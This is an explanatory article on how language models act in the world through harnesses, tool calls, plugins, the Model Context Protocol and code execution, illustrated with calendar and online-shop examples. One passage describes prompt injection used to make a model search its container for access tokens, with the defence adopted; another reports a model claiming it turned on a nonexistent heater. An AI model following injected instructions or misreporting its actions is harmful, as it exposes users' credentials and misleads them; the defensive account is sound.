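# How far language models can act in the world through text: tools, plugins and feedback loops

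## How written text becomes an action

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which book appointments, edit files, search the web or operate laboratory instruments on a person's behalf. In both cases, the model only writes text. A chatbot's software shows that text to a person, while an agent's software also scans it for commands in an agreed format and executes them. How far a language model can act in the world therefore depends on three things that people often confuse: which actions text can express, whether the model picks the right one, and whether the receiving system accepts it.

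### What a model takes in and puts out

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for every word that could follow, including 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". To generate a passage, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special marker that ends the response.

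A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most English words take one token each, but the 12-word title of one of Einstein's German papers takes 27. Software replaces each token with an index number before the text enters the model, and the model outputs a probability for every possible token. Everything in between is arithmetic with values fixed during training. No step opens a file, contacts a server or moves anything, so another program has to act on the output for the model to change anything beyond it.

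A model's context window is the limited stretch of text it can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, compares it to a working memory and counts the response toward the limit. Context windows have become large. Each of the four latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* has a window of one million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

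A language model can't use anything from earlier in a conversation unless software puts it back into the context window for each run. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Let's build a tool-using agent* shows this with a chatbot written in a few lines of code. When a user typed "My shirt is blue" and then asked what colour the shirt was, the chatbot replied that it had no way of seeing or knowing. The fix was to store the conversation and resend all of it with every new message. The result of an action reaches the model in the same way, as text added to the window.

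### A meeting reminder from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a reminder ten minutes before the budget meeting on Tuesday at three. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context, executes its requests and returns the results. Before the model runs, the harness assembles one long text containing the user's sentence and a description of each available tool. A tool is a named operation, and its description gives its name, a plain-language explanation of what it does, and the arguments it takes. These descriptions take up part of the context window, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

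The harness may also add facts that the model could not otherwise get. The prompt that Educated Guesswork recorded for one of OpenAI's open models includes the current date. Without it, a model cannot reliably tell which date "Tuesday" refers to.

The model then generates something like this (the example is invented):

```
{"tool": "create_event",
 "arguments": {
   "title": "Budget meeting",
   "start": "2026-12-08T15:00:00+01:00",
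   "end":   "2026-12-08T15:30:00+01:00",
   "remind_minutes_before": 10}}
```

A tool call is model output in a format that the harness recognises as a request to run a named operation with given arguments. Jurafsky and Martin stress that agents work by the same token prediction as chatbots, and that the only technical difference is that actions are added to the set of things a model can generate. A harness could in principle search ordinary prose for the user's wishes, but Anthropic's *How tool use works* treats such code as a sign that the developer should have defined a tool.

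Developers train models to write tool calls in the expected format. Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with the exact tool definitions it publishes for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files. It reports that the models call these tools more reliably than custom equivalents. A model that has learned to use tools in general can also use a new one, such as a particular calendar, by following its description, without being trained on it.

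Next, the harness parses the call. It separates the tool's name from the arguments, looks the name up in its list of tools and compares the arguments with the tool's definition. The call fails if the end time is missing, or if an argument is the word "ten" where the definition requires a number. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that constrains the model's output to match the definition. These checks cover only the form of the call, so a wrong date, such as 9 December, which is a Wednesday, would still pass. For more safety, a harness can pause at this point and ask the user to approve the event.

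The harness now translates the call into a request that the calendar service accepts. Services publish the requests they accept as an application programming interface, or API, a documented way for one program to request operations from another. Google's reference page *Events* sets out the rules for Google Calendar. The harness sends the request as an HTTP POST, a standard web method for submitting data. The request must contain a start and an end. Each time needs an offset from universal time unless the request names a time zone separately, and a reminder can come at most 40,320 minutes, or four weeks, before the event. The harness also fills in which calendar to use, so the model doesn't have to. OpenAI advises developers never to ask a model for an argument that their own code already has.

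The request also needs proof that the user has allowed it, so the harness attaches an access token, a string that represents a permission the user granted earlier. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text. The model did not write this string and does not need to read it.

Google's servers check the permission and the fields, then write the event into the user's calendar. Here, for the first time, something outside the conversation changes. The servers send back a record of the new event, which the harness might shorten to this (invented again):

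```
{"status": "confirmed",
 "id": "k3v9q0t7",
 "title": "Budget meeting",
 "start": "2026-12-08T15:00:00+01:00",
 "reminder": "popup, 10 minutes before"}
```

The harness appends the reply to the stored conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The model will probably then write a sentence telling the user about the reminder. At 14:50 on Tuesday, Google's software shows the pop-up, whether or not a model is running.

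If the service fails, the harness can return the error message as text in place of the result. The model can then write a different request or tell the user about the problem. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather service that is down. The cycle in which a model requests an action, reads the result and decides the next step is called the agent loop. According to *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), most agents, from coding tools to personal assistants, have this loop at their core.

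The text a tool returns is the model's only evidence that anything happened, unless it checks with another tool. Educated Guesswork illustrates this with fake equipment. Its thermometer was a function that always returned 25, and its heating switch was a function that returned the sentence "The heat is now on". A small model, mistral-small, told the user that it had turned on the heat, though there was no heater. When the switch returned an empty string instead, the same model told the user that it had no access to external tools, even though it had just called two.

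### Model, harness and environment

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes the division of labour this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". The environment is whatever the harness acts on, such as the calendar service in the example, a file system, a website or a robot.

In the reminder example, the model supplies the content of a web request. The harness holds the credentials and sends the request, which changes the calendar. Without the harness, the model's text would only appear on a screen, and the calendar would stay the same.

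Larger systems divide the harness further. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that ran code written by the model in the same container, or isolated computing environment, as the access tokens. An attacker could use prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model will read, to get the model to look through its container and find the tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault on the harness's side, where the model's code cannot reach them. A separate proxy program now fetches the tokens and contacts the outside service, so neither the model nor the main harness program handles them.

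The harness is easy to overlook when someone else runs it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a developer who turns them on usually gets back an answer with the searching already done. The model writes the search requests and Anthropic's software carries them out, though from outside the model seems to have searched the web itself. For this reason, Zhu and Cai attribute any reported result to the whole configured system. Changing the available commands, or the way results come back, can change what the system achieves even if the model stays the same.

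### Three meanings of "text-only"

People call a system "text-only" for three different reasons, which have little to do with one another.

Some models cannot process images, though most newer ones can. According to Anthropic, all of its current models accept text and images and output text. This limit on input does little to restrict what a system can do, since a model that cannot process images can still delete a company's files if its harness runs the shell commands it writes.

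"Text-only" can also mean that text is the model's only connection to the world. This describes the calendar assistant, as well as an agent with access to a bank account or a robot arm, as long as the model only writes and the harness executes. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string, and the harness works the same way whether it is connected to a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. This definition of text-only is slightly too strict about inputs, since OpenAI also lets tools return images and files, but the model's requests are still text.

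In a chat without tools, a language model can affect the world only through a person who reads its text and acts on it. Educated Guesswork calls this arrangement "a brain in a vat".

The calendar assistant only produces text, yet it acts. The common remark that a language model cannot do anything because it "only produces text" therefore confuses two of these meanings. That conclusion holds only for a chat whose text goes to a reader who does nothing in response. The chat and the assistant differ little in engineering terms. The finished agent program in Educated Guesswork has fewer than 350 lines and uses the same model as the chatbot that preceded it.

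### Reach, competence and authority

An action requires reach, competence and authority, and any one of these can be missing when the other two are present. Reach means that some text expresses the action and the harness can deliver that text to a system that offers the operation. Competence means that the model can choose the right action and get its details right. Authority means that the receiving system permits the action.

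A model working through an API can take only the actions the API offers. Google Calendar, for example, has a type of event that comes from Gmail, and according to Google, API callers cannot create events of this type. This holds even if the user owns the calendar and the model fills in every field sensibly, so neither better credentials nor a better model would help.

Suppose a guest at a colleague's meeting asks a model to let the other guests invite more people. The API has a field for this, and the model sets it correctly. According to Google's *Handle API errors*, the API then returns code 403, with a message that only the organiser can change such shared properties. Rewording the request won't help, because the user lacks the authority to make the change. The model can pass the refusal on to the user or suggest asking the organiser.

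The fake thermometer in Educated Guesswork also illustrates missing competence. The tool was available and nothing barred the call, but the user asked for the current temperature without naming a room. The model made up the argument "living room" and reported 25°C, though on some other runs it asked which room the user meant. Zhu and Cai note more generally that a call's arguments can be valid and still be wrong. They also observe that competence and authority do not always go together, since a model that reasons well may have no permission to act and a weak one may receive broad credentials.

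The three failures differ in how easy they are to notice. A refusal normally comes back as an error, though the error can be ambiguous. Google returns the same "Not Found" for a calendar that never existed and for one that the user is not allowed to open, so the model cannot tell whether the identifier is wrong or permission is missing. A failure of competence may produce no error. If the model books the budget meeting for the wrong day, the calendar service still returns "confirmed".

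## The argument that text can reach most digital actions

A calendar is an easy case, because Google publishes the exact request that creates an event. People who build agents usually have a broader claim in mind: that a model which only writes text could carry out most of what a person does at a computer. That claim rests on five premises:

1. Digital systems change state in response to encoded messages, and text can represent any finite message.
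2. Most services accept such messages through an API, a command line, a database language or email, or through a screen whose clicks software can express as coordinates.
3. A harness delivers the text and returns the response.
4. The model writes the right text.
5. The receiving system accepts the sender.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to reach, premise 4 is competence and premise 5 is authority.

### What each premise depends on

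Premise 1 is nearly trivial. Keystrokes, network packets and sensor readings all reach a computer as bits, and any finite string of bits can be written as text. One common method is Base64, which programmers use when a system accepts only plain characters (Josefsson, *Base-N Encodings*, 2006). Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The three bytes that open a JPEG photo (255, 216 and 255) become "/9j/". The receiving program reverses the steps to recover an identical photo.

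Even when a digital action can be expressed as text, the text may be too long for a model to write directly. A three-megabyte photo, for example, takes four million characters in Base64. The model instead writes a short command that makes other software produce or fetch the file.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim that depends heavily on the word "most". Only a count of real tasks can settle how many have a text interface. The number also depends on the owners of services, who decide whether to publish an API and what to leave out of it.

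Satisfying premise 3 is routine engineering for a calendar, but the premise makes two assumptions that are easy to miss: that the text arrives while it is still useful, and that the response comes back in a form the model can use.

Premise 4 is also empirical, and whether it holds depends on the model, the task and the harness. Premise 5 depends mostly on institutions, such as a bank that checks identities or an employer that grants permissions, so a better model does little to change whether it holds.

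### From Unix pipes to language models

The slogan behind the argument, that text is a universal interface, comes from Unix, an operating system whose descendants include Linux and macOS. Programmers at Bell Labs were building Unix in the early 1970s when one of them, Ken Thompson, added pipes. A pipe, typed as a vertical bar, passes one program's output to the next program as input, so `who | grep anna` lists the people logged in and keeps only the lines containing "anna". In Bell Labs' *Creating a programming philosophy from pipes and a tool box* (2002), Thompson's colleague Doug McIlroy recalls the philosophy that grew up around pipes. Programs should do one thing well and work together, and the last rule was: "Write programs that handle text streams, because that is a universal interface."

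Unix favored text because programs that don't read and write simple text are much harder to connect, according to *Basics of the Unix Philosophy*. The chapter also reprints McIlroy's rules as he first published them in 1978. That version doesn't include the phrase "universal interface", but in it McIlroy tells programmers to expect their output to become the input of another program, "as yet unknown". Programmers in 1978 could hardly have foreseen language models, yet these models can use `grep`.

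Roon (2022) applied the maxim to language models in *Text Is the Universal Interface*, an essay the AI company Scale published less than three months before ChatGPT came out. Roon argued that models could do many things nobody thinks of as language once someone had expressed them as text. For example, models had learned to play chess from web pages that record games in a standard notation. In another example, researchers gave a model a list of moves a robot could make and used its output to choose among them. The model favoured finding a sponge before washing the dishes. Roon suggested that businesses look at every process this way, asking what goes in, what comes out and which prompts lead from one to the other.

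Roon does not separate the five premises. The essay is mostly about what a model can work out from text, and Roon leaves delivery and permission to the reader. Roon acknowledges that photos, videos and graphical interfaces sometimes force people to "leave the realm of text". The essay's example is Adept, a startup then trying to make models operate programs such as Excel because the language models of the time could not do so smoothly.

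Two months later, thesephist (2022) objected that only "a vanishingly small slice of knowledge work" takes text in and gives text out. That is true of whole jobs; a bookkeeper, for example, also handles receipts, makes phone calls and follows up with people. But the argument only requires the individual steps to be messages. thesephist also recommended wrapping the model in software that adapts it to work that isn't text in, text out, which is roughly what a harness does.

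### Two meanings of "text"

Recto (2025), in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, argues that Roon conflated two meanings of "text". The first is a data format that programs take in and put out and that people can also read, as when the Unix command `ls` prints a list of files. The second is free-form natural language, such as an email asking a colleague for those files. Classic Unix tools use text only as a data format, whereas language models also take requests in ordinary English. Recto has "no quarrel" with text as a universal data format, but he objects to concluding from this that a model can solve any problem someone can put into words.

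This does not undermine premises 1 to 3, because they need text only as a data format. For example, Google's calendar service receives named fields, not English sentences. Natural language is used earlier, when the user tells the model what to do, so the problems it causes affect premise 4.

Recto makes a good point about premise 4, drawing on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1984 that interfaces "too fuzzy to be precise in" create "an illusion of power". A user can phrase almost any problem in English and the model will return some answer, so being able to state a task is no evidence either way about whether the model can do it. Only measurement can settle that, and the results date quickly. In March 2025, for example, Recto wrote that large software projects do not fit in a context window, which is less true now that windows hold a million tokens.

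Rieck, in *LLMs Are Proof That Unix Won*, defends the comparison with Unix, but his example shows that reaching a system does not guarantee getting the task right. He asked a model, in English, for shell commands that would count the web domains mentioned in a set of Python files. The commands work on his computer but would fail on systems that use the BSD version of `grep`, which lacks one of the options. Unlike the commands he wrote himself, they also do not skip hidden directories. The text reaches the shell on either kind of machine, but whether it is right depends on facts about the machine and the user that nobody had given the model.

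The Unix analogy itself is weak. McIlroy's first rule was that each program should do one thing well, and Recto points out that a language model is a single tool that seems to do everything but does only some of it well. Rieck concedes that the analogy has large holes. But Unix tools have long broken the rule too. The programmer Luu counted the options of common commands and found that `ls` went from 11 in 1979 to 58 in 2017.

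Luu also makes a deeper criticism than Recto's. He writes that calling text a universal format is like calling binary one, since the receiving program still has to parse the text's structure. Some standard Unix commands can't read one another's output for this reason. Premise 1 has the same problem, since a calendar service accepts text but rejects nearly all of it for being in the wrong format. In old Unix pipelines, the user had to remember each program's format. In an agent, the model can read the tool's description and try again after an error message. The criticism therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it makes the argument depend more on premise 4.

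### Instructions survive as text better than observations do

The argument works better for what a model sends than for what it receives. A model can write a complete instruction to click at the point (512, 742) in a few characters, but a text description of the screenshot that showed it where to click leaves out detail. A screenshot measuring 1,280 by 800 has 1,024,000 pixels, while a description of it might be a hundred words long, so many different screens fit the same description. If two of those screens require different clicks, a model that works only from the description must get at least one of them wrong.

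Premise 1 applies to the screenshot, because Base64 can turn it into text without losing a pixel, but a model without image input could make little of the resulting hundreds of thousands of characters. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* returns screenshots in Base64, and software decodes them into images before the model processes them. A text-only model could read a description of the screenshot instead, but the description would leave out some of the detail.

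Descriptions of images leave out details that models need to answer questions about them. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe 657 images, then had a text-only model answer about 33,000 multiple-choice questions from the descriptions. Compared with answering from the images directly, scores fell by 9.2 to 16.4% for strong proprietary models. They fell by 11 to 32.4% for open-source models, and by more than 40% on scenes meant for robots. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) reports a cruder measure: its generated descriptions named 69% of the objects that people had labelled in a standard set of photos. The true share is probably higher, because the test required exact matches and so presumably would not have counted "sofa" for "couch".

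Better describers would narrow these gaps, but they would still have to guess which details will matter, because they write before anyone has asked the question. In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) studied agents that answer questions about things they saw earlier. They took cases where the stored material contained the answer and replaced the stored images with captions written by a model. Only 60.8% or 67.3% of the cases still contained the answer, depending on the captioning model.

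In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues replaced the original images with the reference captions that came with the dataset. A small model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 75.6%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 70.2% to 91.6% on a different set of the cases. The researchers had selected cases in which the reference captions contained the answer. This strongly favored the captions, so the results don't show that text is better than images in general. But they show that a model can accept images without reading them well, and that text can convey visual facts well when its writer includes the right ones.

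Many voice assistants also work through text. One program transcribes the user's words, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that the language model therefore gets no information about emotion, intonation or speaking rate. The loss is small when only the words matter. In a comparison in *AzeroS* (2026), a system of this kind scored 76.05 on a test of spoken questions, against 77.52 for the same family of model given perfect text. Such systems did poorly on a second test, where tone and style mattered. Feeding sound directly to the model helps there, though *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that speech models often retain these cues internally without using them.

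Developers have responded by letting models take in more kinds of input while keeping most of their output as text. Anthropic's computer-use toolset, for example, has 17 operations, including clicking, dragging, typing and scrolling, and the model requests all of them in text. Only two, taking a screenshot and zooming in on part of it, have to return an image. The others can return a reply as short as "OK".

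### Six hard cases

Suppose a company keeps its stock records in an old desktop program that has no API. Premise 2 doesn't require an API, and the model can operate the program through the screen instead. The model asks for a screenshot and writes the coordinates of a button, and the harness moves the mouse there. If the harness shrank the screenshot first, it has to scale the coordinates back up, or the click lands in the wrong place. The program needs no interface for software because it receives ordinary mouse and keyboard input. No premise fails outright, but the argument relies more heavily on premise 4. Anthropic warns that dropdown menus and scrollbars can be tricky for its models, and that the models sometimes proceed as if an action had succeeded, without checking.

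A photographed receipt breaks premise 4, the right text, at least for a model that cannot process images. The model can submit an expense claim as a simple message, but the amount is in the picture. If a transcription tool misses a faint decimal point, the model will write a well-formed claim for the wrong sum. Documents were among the domains with large losses in CaptionQA, and those were clean screenshots rather than crumpled paper. Still, receipts are a mild case, because the question is known in advance. A tool told to return the date, merchant and total avoids most of the guesswork that makes general captions unreliable.

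A live video call is harder, and premise 3 fails here because the harness cannot return the response in usable form. Each packet of sound and video is a finite message and can be encoded, but to take part through text alone, the model would need a running written account of what everyone says, how they say it and what their faces do. If a customer says "fine" through gritted teeth, the transcript records only the word. The model's reply must also be converted to speech before the conversation moves on. A text-only model could easily use the call's chat box, which may be enough for some meetings.

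Fast games break premise 3 through timing alone. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of six kinds of game, including Snake and Tetris, so the models didn't have to interpret images. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model called Jev in five of the six when the game paused for each decision. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. In one round of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the position, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer and the game advanced every 667, so the turn came too late and killed the snake. Since GPT-6.1-sol chose well when the game paused, most of its drop in score comes from late answers rather than bad judgement. Speed doesn't explain everything, though, since no model in the comparison averaged above 16.62 and several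 of the fast ones did worse than Jev.

*VideoGameBench* (2025) found that models' actions were out of date by the time they reached the game, and it includes a version that pauses the game while the model computes its next action. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) instead advances the game clock for each token a model generates, so that a faster server can't improve the score.

Text can also partly solve the timing problem. The harness in *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write a short Python program that watches the screen and plays by itself for up to two minutes. A call to the model took a median of 6.1 seconds, while the program acted about every 0.4 seconds. Across 120 browser games running in real time, the harness raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 38.3 to 68.6%. In games where an idle player loses, the rate rose from 16.7 to 62.5%. The model still produces only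 text, but it writes a program that chooses the moves instead of choosing each move itself. This approach depends on the model foreseeing what the program will encounter, and it helps less in situations that need fresh judgement every second.

Premise 5, acceptance by the receiving system, fails when a login requires a hardware security key. The key is a device that holds a secret and uses it to sign a challenge from a website, which proves that the right device is present. The secret stays in the device, as the CADE Project's *W3C proposes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* (2026) explains, so a harness can't store a copy as it would an access token. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard that governs these logins, also ties each credential to a particular website, so it doesn't work elsewhere.

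The standard requires a test of user presence to sign in, according to a passage Waite quotes on a W3C mailing list. Corbado, a company that sells login software, says the usual test is touching the device. Premise 1 still holds, because the signature is a short string of bytes that could be written in a line or two of Base64. But only the key can compute the signature, and only after a touch. The touch does not establish who touched the device, so any willing person at the desk can do it. Once someone has logged in, the harness can often continue in the open session.

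The last case is a computer with no network connection, which some operators of critical infrastructure use for security. It breaks premise 3 because the harness has no path to the machine, even if the computer has a command line, the model knows the right command, and the owner is happy to have it run. TechTarget's *air gapping* notes that administrators of such machines have to bring in software updates by hand. They could bring in a model's commands the same way, and the machine would run them like any others. Someone would then have to carry the output back, so each turn of the agent loop would take as long as that person's trip.

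## Tools, plugins and running code

A model whose only tool is `create_event` can add events to a calendar and do nothing else. Developers can extend what it can do by writing more tools, connecting whole services through plugins and protocols, or letting the model write and run programs. The example for all of these is an invented online shop with 2,000 orders. Some customers pressed the order button twice, and the owner wants a model to find and refund the duplicate orders.

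### Single tools and how models learn to call them

To let the model refund an order, a developer writes a definition like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund one order in full. This cannot be undone.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-0417"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["duplicate", "damaged", "other"]}
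    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` is a schema, a formal description of a valid request. It requires two text arguments and allows only three values for `reason`. The harness can therefore reject a call that gives "customer is annoyed" as the reason, but not one that names the wrong order. If the owner wants a limit of €50 per refund, the developer has to put it in the code behind the tool, where nothing the model writes can change it.

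Early systems learned to use particular tools during training. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned to answer questions using a web browser from demonstrations and comparisons supplied by contractors. Toolformer (2023) learned to call APIs. According to Zhu and Cai, it learned which calls are useful and how to use the returned values to predict the text that follows. Later models learned the general skill of using tools, which OpenAI calls function calling, and can use a tool such as `refund_order` from its definition alone.

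Models can also learn by trial and error. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine consumer apps with 457 API operations. One typical task is to pay two friends what the user owes them for a trip, after finding the amounts in the user's text messages. Nobody showed the model the correct sequence of calls. It tried each task six times, and automatic tests checked whether it had made the requested changes and no others. The reward for each attempt was the share of tests it passed.

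The training then compared each attempt's score with the average of the other five. If one attempt passed every test while the others averaged 40%, the difference was 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and the training made the text the model had written in that attempt more likely. If an attempt scored below the others' average, its text became less likely. After training on only 24 scenarios, the model scored nine percentage points higher than OpenAI's much larger o1. It also gave up after a failed call about a third as often as before. Before training, it had tended to make up placeholder passwords instead of looking up the real ones; afterward, the word "dummy" appeared in its reasoning about a sixth as often.

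### ChatGPT plugins

Writing every tool by hand is slow, and many services already have a machine-readable description of their API. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, announced in March 2023, reused these descriptions. A developer published a description in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists an API's operations and their arguments, along with a short manifest file. The manifest gave the plugin's name, a sentence telling the model what the plugin was for, and the location of the OpenAPI file. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT placed this documentation in the context window and the model wrote requests to match. Our shop would have needed little more than an OpenAPI entry for its refund operation.

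Rickard pointed out in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* that a plugin did no language processing of its own. It was an ordinary API server with a description, so in theory it should work with later models too. A plugin could also be quick to build. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, Willison (2023) described one he made the day after the announcement. His program Datasette, which publishes data online, already accepted queries in the database language SQL, and he knew that GPT models could write SQL. A single operation that accepts any SQL query can answer far more questions than a dozen operations that each run a fixed query.

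The plugins lasted about a year. OpenAI ended new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its community forum. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, was that GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that people can set up without coding) now had all the same features. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said more bluntly that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning roughly that not enough people wanted them. He said this in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down. Neither reason was a fault in the mechanism, and today's systems still give the model a description of a service and let it write the request.

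The word "plugin" has since returned with a broader meaning. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) dates the change to 9 July 2026, when OpenAI replaced its app directory with a Plugin Directory. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now bundle connections to several services with written instructions for using them, and some plugins contain only instructions. Installing a plugin does not give the model any authority the user lacks. The user must still authorise the account, and the service's own permissions still apply. OpenAI is also phasing out GPTs for some customers, and stopped the creation of new ones in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026.

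### The Model Context Protocol

A plugin from 2023 worked only in ChatGPT, so a company that also wanted to serve Claude users had to build a second connection. If every pairing of ten AI applications and 100 services needs its own connection, developers have to build and maintain 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each application and service implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations. OpenAI wrote in its plugin announcement that it expected such open standards to emerge. Anthropic introduced one in 2024, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Timms reports that OpenAI adopted it in 2025. His company, which sells a shared inbox for Gmail, offers the same 47 tools to ChatGPT and Claude through one MCP server.

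An MCP server is a program that describes a service's tools and runs them on request. The harness contains a matching client. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the messages they exchange. For the shop, the exchange would begin with the client sending a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions, including `refund_order`, along with the length of time for which the client may reuse the list. The list can depend on the caller's permissions, so a trainee's assistant might get `list_orders` but not `refund_order`. The harness copies the definitions into the context window. When the model decides to refund an order, the client sends this:

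```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_order",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "A-0417", "reason": "duplicate"}}}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The server checks the caller's permission and the arguments, makes the refund and replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
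            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Refunded order A-0417: EUR 24.00"}]}}
```

The harness adds the text to the context window and runs the model again. If the shop requires confirmation first, the server can return an `input_required` result with a question for the user. The client then repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

MCP treats errors differently depending on whether the model can probably fix them. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the client may keep from the model. But if the model asks to refund an order that the shop has already refunded, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error. The specification advises clients to pass such results to the model so it can correct itself.

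The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake and the session that could follow it, so every request now carries what the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls, which puts part of the bookkeeping into the model's own text. The protocol's developers say this approach works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier, though a model that miscopies it will get an error or possibly the wrong basket.

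MCP is now widely used. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same package. The announcement also includes a better sign of use from Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, where agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries. Zapier, which links business software, offers more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions through a single MCP connection.

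Zhu and Cai stress that the protocol does not establish that a server is honest, that its tools are safe or that a successful call achieved what the user wanted. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but developers can leave this out. A stricter rule forbids clients from trusting the labels that a server attaches to describe how its tools behave, unless they trust the server itself.

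### What a long tool list costs

Because MCP makes tools easy to add, harnesses can end up with too many of them. The definition of `refund_order` takes roughly a hundred tokens. At that size, Timms's 47 tools would take about 4,700 tokens, a small part of a million-token window, but Zapier's 40,000 actions would take four million, four times the window. The harness has to include the list every time it runs the model, so even the 47 tools add up to about 240,000 tokens over 51 runs.

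Caching reduces the cost of processing the same text again, and under MCP, servers should return their tools in a fixed order so that caches keep working. But caching does not free space in the context window or make it easier for the model to choose a tool. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the specification suggests that the client put a server identifier in front of each tool's name, but the model still has to pick the right one.

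With tool search, the harness keeps the full catalogue outside the context window and gives the model one tool for searching it. The model might search for "refund an order", receive the three closest definitions and call one of them. In the shop example, this would put about 300 tokens of definitions in the window instead of the whole catalogue. Searching takes an extra turn, and if the search misses the right tool, the model may wrongly conclude that no such tool exists.

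The AppWorld agent that Chen and colleagues trained did something similar by looking up documentation before it called an unfamiliar operation. Its lookups rose by about 60% during training, although the reward depended only on completing the task. Looking things up evidently helped the agent complete tasks, at least in an environment with 457 operations to choose from.

Skill files apply the same idea to instructions. Alpic, which writes about building such apps, describes a skill as a text file that explains what an app is for, when to use it and how to work with it. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, plugins give ChatGPT new things it can do, while skills record how the user wants them done. The shop's skill file might include instructions to treat two orders as duplicates only if the customer placed them within ten minutes of each other, and never to refund gift cards automatically.

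A harness can keep a one-line summary of each skill in the context window and load the full file only when a task needs it. Loading thirty skills of 1,000 tokens each would take 30,000 tokens, while thirty 30-token summaries and one full file take 1,900. A skill makes the model more competent but doesn't change its reach or authority. It is also only advice, so the model may overlook the line about gift cards, whereas a limit in the code behind `refund_order` always applies.

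### One program in place of fifty calls

Suppose the shop's `list_orders` tool returns 100 orders at a time, and that 30 of the 2,000 orders are duplicates. Working with separate tool calls, the model would write requests like these:

```
{"tool": "list_orders",  "arguments": {"page": 1}}
{"tool": "list_orders",  "arguments": {"page": 2}}
...
{"tool": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-0417", "reason": "duplicate"}}
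...
```

With one call per turn, the model needs 51 turns: 20 to read the orders, 30 to refund the duplicates and one to report the result. It also has to find the duplicates itself by comparing 2,000 records in its context window. If each record takes 60 tokens, the orders take up 120,000 tokens. The harness resends the pages already read with every later turn, so the model would process about 4.9 million tokens of order data over the whole job, although caching would make most of them cheaper.

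If the harness has a tool that runs Python, the model can write a program instead:

```python
seen = set()
refunded = []
for page in range(1, 21):
    for order in shop.list_orders(page=page):
        key = (order.customer, order.product, order.date)
        if key in seen:
            shop.refund_order(order_id=order.id, reason="duplicate")
            refunded.append(order.id)
        seen.add(key)
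print(len(refunded), refunded)
```

The program records each combination of customer, product and date, and refunds any order that repeats one. The model uses one turn to write the program and another to report its output. The orders never enter the context window, and the model would need the same number of turns for 200,000 orders.

| Method | Model turns | Order records in the context window |
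|---|---|---|
| One order per call | 2,031 | 2,000 |
| 100 orders per call | 51 | 2,000 |
| One program | 2 | None |
| A program that lists the duplicates, then one that refunds them | 3 | 30 pairs |

Some harnesses let a model request several tools in one turn. The model could then request all 20 pages together and make all 30 refunds together, which would reduce the task to three turns. But the 2,000 records would still have to pass through the context window, and the model would have to compare them by reading.

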